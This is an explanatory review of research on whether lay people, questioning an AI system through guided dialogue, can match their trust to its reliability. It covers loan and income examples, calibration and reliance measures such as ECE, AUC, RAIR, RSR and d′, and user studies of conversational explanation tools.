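# Whether lay people can judge an AI decision through guided dialogue, and how well their trust matches its reliability

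## What lay people are asked to judge, and what a guided dialogue is

Organisations use artificial intelligence to analyse CVs, mark school exams and assess loan applications. European law classes these uses as high-risk, according to Euronews in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). In a guided dialogue, people without technical training examine such a decision over several turns, which the interface or the AI structures by offering questions, answering them or asking them. Its designers hope that people can then tell which decisions deserve trust. Researchers disagree about whether questioning an AI informs people or mainly persuades them. One alternative is to have the system question the user. Some researchers would rather have people look at the system's record and at evidence they can check.

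Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman's loan application. By asking questions in a chat window, she learns that her short credit history counted most, that the system would have approved a loan a third smaller, and that it judges 85 in 100 applicants correctly. She still has to work out whether it was right to refuse her. She may never find out, because without the loan she can't show whether she would have repaid it.

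### The person who asks

The applicant is a layperson with no training in machine learning and no expertise in lending. The participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan experiment, come close to this description. They rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 1.83 for loan applications and 1.32 for AI-assisted loan approval.

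Lay people encounter AI decisions either as the person affected or as someone who decides with AI advice. A loan applicant sees one decision, which matters a lot to her. She cannot overrule it, but she can appeal, apply elsewhere or let the matter go. A loan officer in his first week at the bank sees many applications, each with a recommendation from the system that he can follow or override.

In most experiments, participants act as the loan officer. They are usually members of the public who work online for pay, and no real customer is waiting for their answer. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran a study like this with 306 participants, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Each loan application had eleven details, including income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first judged on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy.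 Then they saw the AI's prediction, with some form of explanation, and could change their answer. The researchers chose loans partly because most lay people know the setting well enough to form an opinion.

The EU AI Act lets people affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, official text as amended to July 2026). The article does not mention error rates. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It is unclear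 how the right works until then.

So the law provides for the applicant, while the experiments mostly test the officer. Findings about one may not carry over to the other, because a refused applicant has much more reason to look for a flaw in the decision than a paid participant working through made-up cases.

### Trustworthiness, stated trust and reliance

The phrase "trust in AI" can refer to three things that are easily confused. Trustworthiness is how far a system, or a single decision it makes, deserves to be relied on. In the experiments this nearly always means accuracy, which for the bank's system is 85 correct decisions in 100. Stated trust is what the officer reports when a researcher asks him, such as 6 out of 7 on a rating scale, or a 90% chance that this particular refusal is right. Reliance is whether he follows the system's advice.

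Stated trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each differ from the others. A loan officer may think highly of the system but still work through a large loan himself because a mistake would be expensive, or he may doubt the system but follow it because he has forty files to clear before lunch. Stated trust can also differ from trustworthiness. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), a small study with a loan approval game, participants expressed more acceptance of even a deliberately less accurate AI if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The study measured trust by self-report, so it doesn't show whether the same people would also have followed more of the bad advice.

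The officer can judge trustworthiness at two levels. He can ask whether the system is good enough to use, and whether this refusal is one of the 15 in 100 that are wrong. If he puts 85% trust in every decision, his trust matches the system's average reliability, but he still cannot tell which refusals to overturn.

The idea that trust should match what a machine can do predates current AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation too much, from disuse, in which they neglect automation that would have helped them. If the loan officer accepts a wrong refusal, that is misuse, or overreliance, and if he overrides a correct one, that is disuse, or underreliance.

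John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), judged trust itself by how well it matches a system's capability. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, summarise this standard in three terms. Calibration means that trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Resolution means that trust changes when trustworthiness changes, so the officer becomes more careful after an update makes the system worse. Specificity means telling the parts of a system apart, for instance knowing that it does well with salaried applicants and badly with the self-employed. Researchers have since used several measures of calibration, which do not always agree.

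Liao and Sundar also use categories from the same line of research to describe what trust in a machine can rest on: performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). The applicant's questions about which details counted and what would have changed the result concern process, and her question about errors concerns performance. She has not asked about purpose, even though the bank's interests differ from hers.

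### How people infer what they cannot see

Lee and See's standard requires the officer to match his trust to the system's reliability, which he cannot observe directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) tries to describe how people make this judgement from what they can observe. Its trustworthiness assessment model borrows from psychological research on how people judge each other's personality, which they can't observe directly either. For example, people may infer from someone's colourful clothes and talkativeness that the person is an extravert.

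The model begins with the person's own standards, which are like a list of requirements. A system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which it meets those requirements for a given task, so it depends on the person as well as the system. In the paper's example, a novice may find 85% accuracy good enough because he would do worse alone, while an expert requires 95%. Most experiments leave out the person's standards and use accuracy alone to measure trustworthiness.

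Nobody can directly observe an AI system's actual trustworthiness, and even its accuracy is an estimate from a limited set of cases. People judge how trustworthy it seems from cues such as a published error rate, an explanation, a certificate, a company logo, the look of the screen, or an output that seems odd. Whether this perceived trustworthiness leads to trust depends on how willing the person is to trust in general, and whether trust leads to reliance depends on the stakes.

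The inference can fail at four points, and the first two concern the system. First, the cue may not be relevant. Performance on the task is a relevant cue, a brand's popularity is much less relevant, and a humanlike manner may not be relevant at all, because a designer can give one to any system regardless of what it can do. Second, a relevant cue may not be available. For example, the bank may have a record of the system's past mistakes but show it to nobody.

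The remaining two points concern the person. Detection fails when the person misses a cue that is there, perhaps because the link to the error record is faint or the officer is in a hurry. Utilisation fails when the person sees the cue but gives it too much or too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to the results of large-scale testing, and more weight to an error at the start of an interaction than to the same error later.

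A person can therefore assess a system carefully and still misjudge it. If the bank's system handles self-employed applicants badly and no available cue points to this, the officer who trusts it on their files has made a justified but inaccurate assessment. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming the person for poorly calibrated trust here; the remedy is to make the missing cue available. Cues can also come from other people, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. These save the officer from examining the system himself, but they reflect the standards of whoever issued them, which may differ from his.

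This is a conceptual proposal. Studies support some of its links, but it leaves open how people combine many cues into one judgement. It suggests that a dialogue could help because asking questions can make cues available and bring them to the applicant's notice, but she still has to weigh them. The dialogue is also a cue itself, since Liao and Sundar count interaction among the channels through which a system conveys its trustworthiness. They expect people who lack the motivation or ability for careful examination to fall back on rules of thumb. Whether a refusal is right or wrong, a patient and fluent reply invites the rule of thumb that a system that explains itself so well must know what it is doing.

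### What the system can answer

Three kinds of explanation recur in these dialogues:

- A feature importance answer ranks the details of the application by how strongly each pushed the result towards approval or refusal.
- A counterfactual answer gives the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the result.
- A what-if answer shows the system's new prediction after the user has changed one or more details.

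All of them describe the system, but they don't establish whether the applicant would repay. A refusal can still be wrong even when the account of how the system reached it is accurate. These descriptions help her judge the refusal when she can recognise that a reason is bad, for instance if the system counted a debt she paid off years ago.

Telling people how often the system errs is a different kind of answer. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) has a table that matches kinds of user question to kinds of answer. Its row for performance lists accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, and a description of the system's strengths and limits. The table builds on a question bank from *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study with industry design practitioners which concluded that the right explanation depends on the user's question.

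### Four forms of guided dialogue

The simplest form of guided dialogue is a fixed menu of questions. He and colleagues built one with five entries. Participants could ask how a given detail influences creditworthiness in general, which details mattered most for the current prediction, what minimum change would switch it, what would happen with different input, and which sequence of steps led to the result. Each entry used an established explanation method, which returned a chart, a short text or a new prediction. A menu suits people who would not know what to ask, and He and colleagues note that many users cannot put into words what they need to know. But users can ask only the questions the designer thought of. The refused applicant could ask two of her questions through this menu, but it has no entry for how often the system errs.

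In the second form, people type whatever they like and a large language model answers. He and colleagues also tested this form, with language model agents that based their replies on the output of the explanation methods. This matters because a language model that answers from the conversation alone can give a plausible reason for the refusal that played no part in the decision, and the applicant has no way to notice.

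The system can also question the user. Before it shows the officer a recommendation, it might ask what he would decide and why, or which detail in the file counts against his view. The officer then has his own position to compare with the advice, and he has to work out some of the reasoning that an explanation would otherwise have given him. This form suits the person who decides better than the person affected, since the applicant has no decision to make.

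Finally, two systems can argue in front of the officer, one for granting the loan and the other for refusing it. Each can attack the other's points, and the officer decides between them. He doesn't have to think of the right question himself, because each system has an incentive to expose weak spots in the other's case, but he must tell a sound argument from one that is merely more persuasive, on a subject about which both systems may have more information than he does.

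## How the match between trust and reliability is measured

To find out whether any of these dialogues works, researchers have to measure how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability. They can test whether people trust an accurate system more than an inaccurate one, or whether people trust a single system's correct decisions more than its wrong ones.

### Comparing one system with another

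*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 papers, selected from more than 1000, on experiments that tried to match people's trust to a system's ability. A paper qualified only if the researchers had measured trust, defined or varied the system's ability, and compared the two. Studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation did not qualify, because nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is. Many health care papers did not qualify because they aimed to increase trust regardless of the system's capabilities.

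Researchers most often built several versions of a system and compared how much people trusted each. In one experiment, the versions were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. If trust ratings rise with reliability, researchers using this method call the trust calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues object that the method shows only whether people rank the systems correctly. For example, people who rate the 90% system at 6 out of 7 and the 60% system at 5 out of 7 rank them correctly but may still trust the weaker system far too much.

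Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, in some cases changing the reliability while the same person was using the system. The correlation shows how closely trust follows changes in reliability. But it can be high even when a person's trust swings wildly with every change, or is always much too high but rises and falls with reliability.

In 18 of the papers, the researchers compared participants' behaviour with an ideal. In one of these experiments, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check an image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could therefore work out how many images it made sense to delegate to an aid of a given reliability. Delegating 18 might count as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little. This method distinguishes too much trust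 from too little, but a participant who delegates 18 images may just want less work. A participant may also delegate the right number but choose the wrong images.

On these measures, people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Some studies in the survey found that the difference was too small, because people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. In one study, people rated a system that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. Most of the 96 papers varied the system's reliability, so they are mainly evidence about whether people can tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones, and much weaker evidence about whether people can identify a single system's wrong decisions.

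### The trouble with trust questionnaires

Sixteen of the surveyed studies used the same questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and some researchers used a single question of their own. Both methods measure trust in points, which have no unit in common with accuracy. If the bank's system is right 85% of the time, there is no way to tell whether the officer's trust should be 5 out of 7 or 6. The point 85% of the way from 1 to 7 is 6.1, but nothing in the wording of the questions makes 6.1 points mean 85% correct decisions. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that the two scales can't be compared directly. A questionnaire can therefore show that trust went up, but not that it is now too high.

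Many questionnaires also ask about more than accuracy. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on validating trust questionnaires, describes an influential account in which trust rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Of these, only ability is closely related to how often a system is right. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measured trust with four statements, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." An applicant who suspects the bank's motives has good reason to disagree with that statement, even if the system never makes a mistake.

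Trust ratings only loosely predict what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 participants judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with the help of an AI prediction. The correlation between their trust, measured by questionnaire, and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425, or 18% of the differences, between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations.

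### Stated confidence: ECE and AUC

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking people how likely a decision is to be right. They can then compare an answer of 70% with the share of decisions that turn out to be correct. Two measures are common for such answers, and Steyvers and colleagues used both to compare people's confidence in a language model with its accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the decisions into groups of similar confidence:

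$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of that group that was correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ the person's average stated confidence in that group's decisions. An ECE of 0 is best.

AUC (area under the curve) is a measure of discrimination, meaning the ability to give more trust to correct decisions than to wrong ones. Researchers pair every correct decision with every wrong one and check which of the two received more confidence:

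$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the correct decision got more} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions, and User A states 70% confidence in each one. All ten decisions fall into one group, in which stated confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. The 7 correct and 3 wrong decisions form 21 pairs, and every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 10.5 / 21 = 0.5.

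User B says 90% for six of the correct decisions and one of the wrong ones, and 50% for the other three.

| User B's stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 6 | 85.7% | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 16.7 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the decisions gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.08. The AUC compares each correct decision with each wrong one, which gives 21 pairs. The correct decision received more confidence in 12 pairs (six correct decisions at 90% and two wrong ones at 50%), equal confidence in 8, and less in 1. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (12 + 4) / 21 = 0.76.

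User A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which decision to reject. User B is slightly miscalibrated, but his estimates are useful. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. If User B overturns the three decisions he put at 50%, he corrects two of the AI's three errors and makes one correct decision wrong. He then has 8 out of 10 right, compared with 7 for the AI alone.

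A high AUC is not enough either. Someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct decision and 99% in every wrong one has an AUC of 1, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. In practice, this person would probably accept every decision, including the wrong ones. Their ECE of about 0.30 does reveal the problem.

ECE does not show the direction of the gap, so a person who is ten points too trusting gets the same score as one who is ten points too doubtful. It also depends on how researchers group the decisions, and small groups make it unstable. In user B's group of three, one more correct decision would have raised the share of correct decisions from 33% to 67%.

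When a system is highly accurate, poor discrimination is hard to see from the ECE. If the system gets 95 of 100 decisions right, a person who says 95% every time has an ECE of 0 and catches none of the five errors. A person who says 100% every time would never check anything, yet has an ECE of only 0.05, which is better than user B's 0.08. The bank may find five errors in a hundred acceptable, but an applicant who is wrongly refused gains nothing from the 95 correct decisions.

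### What people do with the advice: RAIR and RSR

Many experiments record what people do instead of asking them for a probability. According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), people should ideally follow the AI's recommendations if and only if the recommendations are correct. Researchers disagree on how to measure distance from this ideal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure it, 20 of them with lay users or online crowd workers. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the AI's, and eight the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the advice. Agreement and switching are only good if the AI was right, which neither fraction takes into account.

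In the experiment on university students, the rate of agreement with the AI matched its accuracy, even though participants often accepted its wrong predictions. The AI was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%, and participants agreed with it 73% of the time. Their final accuracy was also 73%. Because each case had only two possible answers, these figures imply that participants accepted about 82% of the correct predictions and about half of the wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues add that high agreement need not reflect trust, since the user and the AI may have had the same answer from the start.

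Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to decide twice, before and after they see the AI's advice. The researchers set aside all cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because there they can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on himself. They use the remaining cases for two ratios:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, person switched}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}$$

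$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, person kept own answer}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), RAIR stands for "relative positive AI reliance" and RSR for "relative positive self-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues leave out the word "positive". The loan experiment by He and colleagues used both ratios.

Suppose the officer judges 20 applications and disagrees with the AI on 12 of them.

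| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept his own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (8 cases) | 6 | 2 |
| AI wrong (4 cases) | 3 | 1 |

He made 6 of a possible 8 switches, so his RAIR is 0.75. He kept his own answer in 1 case out of 4, so his RSR is 0.25. His high RAIR doesn't show that he used the advice well, because he switched at the same 75% rate when the AI was wrong. Switching at random 75% of the time would have given him the same scores on average. When RAIR and RSR add up to 1, the person shows no discrimination between right and wrong advice, however high one of the scores is.

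This check changes how we interpret some published results. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw which words contributed to it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% |

Participants in the verdict-only group switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong. They kept most of their correct answers because they rarely switched at all. This suggests that their high RSR does not show that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it that way.

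With the highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%, so participants may have had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people accept more advice, because otherwise RSR would have fallen significantly. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. The rise in RAIR only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR, though not significant, may still be real.

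Explanations can also move the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than feature importance did, and to a lower RSR than no explanation did. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. But we would expect this pattern if people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

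RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. If the officer and the system both wrongly refuse two of the 20 applicants, neither ratio changes. This could matter a good deal for lay people, who may be convinced by the same wrong reasons the system relies on. The alternative that Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but only two of their 22 papers use it.

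Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Spillner and colleagues compared participants who decided before seeing the AI's prediction with others who saw it immediately. Those who decided first accepted more of the wrong predictions, although earlier research had suggested that deciding first would reduce overreliance. RAIR and RSR also only work for people who have a decision to make. The refused applicant gives no first answer that she could later switch, so these measures can't be used to find out whether a dialogue helped her.

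### Accepting more or distinguishing better

If people accept more correct advice after a dialogue, they may have become better at recognising it, or they may have become more willing to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory can be used to separate these two effects. Researchers first applied it to tasks such as spotting a faint signal on a radar screen, where an observer who reports a signal every time never misses one but also gives a false alarm whenever there is no signal.

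The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the officer as more or less convincing. Correct advice is on average more convincing than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The officer accepts whatever exceeds a certain level, which is his acceptance threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average for correct advice and the average for wrong advice, in standard deviations:

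$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of correct advice he accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong advice he accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If he accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. A common measure of the threshold is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$, where a lower value means he accepts advice more readily.

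Suppose that before a dialogue people accept 75% of correct advice and 53% of wrong advice. Afterwards they accept 90% and 75%.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 53% | 0.67 − 0.08 ≈ 0.60 | −0.37 |
| After | 90% | 75% | 1.28 − 0.67 ≈ 0.61 | −0.98 |

Sensitivity (d′) stays near 0.6 while the threshold drops sharply, so people accept more AI decisions but are no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. Subtracting the percentages would make them look worse at this, because the gap shrinks from 22 points to 15. It shrinks because percentages have less room to move near 100%, and d′ corrects for this.

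An experiment with a fairly good AI can still show better decisions after a dialogue even though nobody learned to spot an error. If the AI is right in 70% of cases and there are two possible answers, the people in this example go from about 67% correct final decisions to about 71%. If the AI is right only half the time, the same change takes them from 61% down to 57.5%.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The researchers found no evidence that explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice differently when it was right than when it was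 wrong, and they warn against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. A greater readiness to follow advice of either kind would explain the gain, though failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none.

Measuring d′ requires many cases of wrong advice, and good systems produce few. If a system is right 95% of the time, an officer who works through 20 files meets one error on average. Researchers therefore tend to choose cases where the AI fails more often. The model in the hotel review experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them enough errors to count, but also meant that participants received advice no better than chance. People who rarely meet an error may be less watchful than these participants were.

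The formula for d′ also assumes that correct and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they seem. If researchers calculate d′ over all the advice, they include cases where people already had the same answer as the AI. An officer who knows something about lending will agree with correct advice more often than with wrong advice before asking any questions, so to credit a dialogue with an improvement, researchers need a comparison group that saw the same advice without the dialogue.

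## The case that questioning an AI lets people judge it

Supporters of dialogue want people to be able to question an AI as they would question a person, and expect this to help them judge its decisions. When a bank employee turns down an applicant in person, the applicant can ask why. She may object that the missed payment in her file was the bank's own error, and the employee then either changes his mind or gives another reason. Nobody could have written the right explanation beforehand, because her objection only came up while they were talking.

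### Explanation as an exchange

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied how such exchanges run. They labelled every step of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, Reddit question sessions, US Supreme Court hearings and chatbot conversations, and derived a common pattern. One person asks a question, and the other either answers or first asks what the question means. The questioner then accepts the answer, asks a follow-up or disputes it. After a dispute, the two can go back to explaining.

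People argued in nearly every kind of human conversation in the collection, but hardly ever with a chatbot. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same transcripts, reports that people almost never gave a chatbot the background to their question, perhaps because they assumed the chatbot could not use it. These chatbots were weak by current standards, and people may tell a modern language model more, but it still cannot answer doubts that they don't express.

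The researchers then tried the pattern on 14 players of a railway-building computer game. An assistant predicted the opponent's plans, and the players could question or dispute its predictions in a chat window. A hidden human operator wrote the replies. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the pattern, partly because the operator was following it too. The experiment suggests that people will talk to a machine in this form, but it did not measure whether they learned anything.

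Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, sets a stricter standard, by which an explanation succeeds only if it transfers understanding from the explainer to the questioner. The two test whether it has by switching to an examination dialogue. For instance, the bank's system might ask the applicant what the system would have decided if her credit history had been two years longer. Madumal and colleagues found no separate stage of this kind in their transcripts. In their model, the questioner only confirms that she has understood, which is weak evidence because people also say "I see" to be polite or to end a conversation.

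*Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 publications on dialogue-based explanation, selected from 1,339 search results. None of the systems could check whether a dialogue had reached its goal, and conversations often ended when the user lost interest. The systems also could not detect when a question rested on a false assumption.

### Why one explanation is not enough

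The case also rests on how much people's questions differ. The question bank in *Questioning the AI* has nine categories. Four cover the system's training data, output, performance and overall logic. The other five cover why it gave a particular result, why it did not give another, what would happen with different input, what change would produce a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. The researchers discussed these categories with 20 design practitioners at IBM, who often ranked "why" questions near the top. Users ask "why" mainly when a result surprises them, and they usually want to know why the system did not give the result they expected.

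One practitioner worked on a tool for managing sales stock. An explanation method gave the boot cut as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, and she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. A fixed explanation cannot cover such questions, because its designer does not know which alternative each user has in mind.

The same practitioners repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, partly because they doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure. Yet the error rate is better evidence of a system's trustworthiness than most of the other answers. The ranking may reflect the designers' views more than the users', since the researchers did not ask any users.

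In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who already worked with explanation software, none of them lay people. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers studying models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewer did, and 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation. Many imagined questioning a model as they would a colleague who has to account for a diagnosis. Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate the explanations were.

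The people interviewed strongly wanted a tool they did not yet have, but the interviews cannot show that it would improve anyone's judgement. Lay people may also lack the knowledge that makes a doctor's follow-up questions useful.

### The argument in three premises

Lakkaraju and colleagues do say what a good dialogue should achieve. It should encourage trust when further questions reveal that a model is right for the right reasons, and reduce trust when they reveal otherwise. To get from asking questions to this result, a supporter needs three premises:

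1. Asking questions improves people's understanding of the model.
2. People who understand the model can tell when it is wrong.
3. People who see that it is wrong trust it less and stop following it in those cases.

All three have to hold for the same people. The dialogue doesn't help an officer who understands the system but misses its errors, or one who notices an error but follows the advice anyway.

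### Whether asking improves understanding

An answer about a model can improve people's understanding of it only if the answer is true. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that computes its answers instead of composing them freely. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10.

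A language model first translates the user's question into a short program, which selects the patients over 30, raises their BMI by 10 and requests new predictions. TalkToModel runs this program on the data and the diabetes model. The diabetes model now predicts diabetes in 69.9% of these patients, up from 53.2%. TalkToModel then inserts the figures into a prewritten sentence. If the user then asks how important BMI is "for the over thirty group", TalkToModel can reuse the earlier selection.

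To answer a "why" question, TalkToModel runs several methods that rank the patient's details by importance, and keeps the most faithful ranking. It tests a ranking by adding random noise to the details at the top and measuring how far the prediction moves:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\,\right|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the patient's data, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise in trial $n$, and $m$ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which details receive noise. TalkToModel calculates this score for the top detail alone, then for the top two, and so on up to half of the details, and adds up the results. The total is high if the ranking has found the details that matter. This tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which may itself be wrong.

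Translating questions into programs is less reliable. Depending on the dataset, the best language model produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of the test questions that paid online workers had reworded. If a program is wrong but still runs, the user gets a correct answer to a question she did not ask. The replies restate which patients and changes they refer to, so an attentive user can notice the mismatch.

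In the user study, 45 healthcare workers answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a conventional dashboard of charts and menus. Forty-three of them had at most read about machine learning. But they worked in health care, so they were not lay people on the medical question the model was deciding.

| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
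|---|---|---|
| Questions they gave an answer to | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Correct among those answers | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Correct among all questions | about 49% | about 79% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Across all participants, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning also took part, and every answer they gave with TalkToModel was correct.

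These are large differences, but answering the test questions was close to looking something up. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the model's prediction about patient 49, which a user could type into TalkToModel almost word for word. Finding the same answer on the dashboard took several steps. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about which details mattered most for a single prediction. The study shows that people without technical training can get facts about a model through conversation, but it doesn't show what they can do with those facts afterward.

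Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. They recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 107 of them, most of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning applications as moderate or lower. The model used details such as age and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first guessed the income group of several people without seeing the model's output. In the learning phase, they guessed for new cases, saw the model's prediction and received explanations. One group of 54 people got a written report with all the explanations, while the other group of 53 chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same explanations: feature importance, counterfactual and what-if answers, the conditions that would keep the prediction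 the same, and how an attribute's values were distributed in the data.

After each case, participants predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the same person. At the end, they predicted, without help, how the model would classify the people from the first phase. This final test resembles Walton's examination because participants had to use what they had understood.

The dialogue group did better on it (p = 0.004). Judging by the test statistic, this p-value appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still clearly significant. The same statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would beat a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The groups' initial guesses had not differed significantly.

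Other measures showed no significant difference. The dialogue group did no better on the altered cases during the learning phase, did not feel they understood the model better, and were no more confident in their final predictions.

The researchers also compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with 15 who improved least. Those who improved most typically asked first which attributes mattered most, then what would happen if single attributes changed, and they asked more questions overall. Those who improved least more often started with single attributes, without first asking which mattered most, and stopped sooner. Both groups rated the answers about changing a single attribute as the least useful, although those who improved most had asked for them much more often. People may therefore be poor judges of which questions help them, which would be a reason to guide the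 dialogue. But the researchers did not assign these sequences, so more attentive people may have both asked more and learned more.

The result has other weak points. The researchers excluded 93 of the 200 participants, some because they justified answers in the final test with an attribute that was pure noise. This removes inattentive people, but it may also remove people who had learned little, perhaps more from one group than the other. The researchers also deliberately used easy material. They used medical data in a trial run with 80 computer science students, and some students looked terms up or guessed. The researchers then switched to income, which most people know something about. Lay people facing a medical decision would have the same difficulty as those students.

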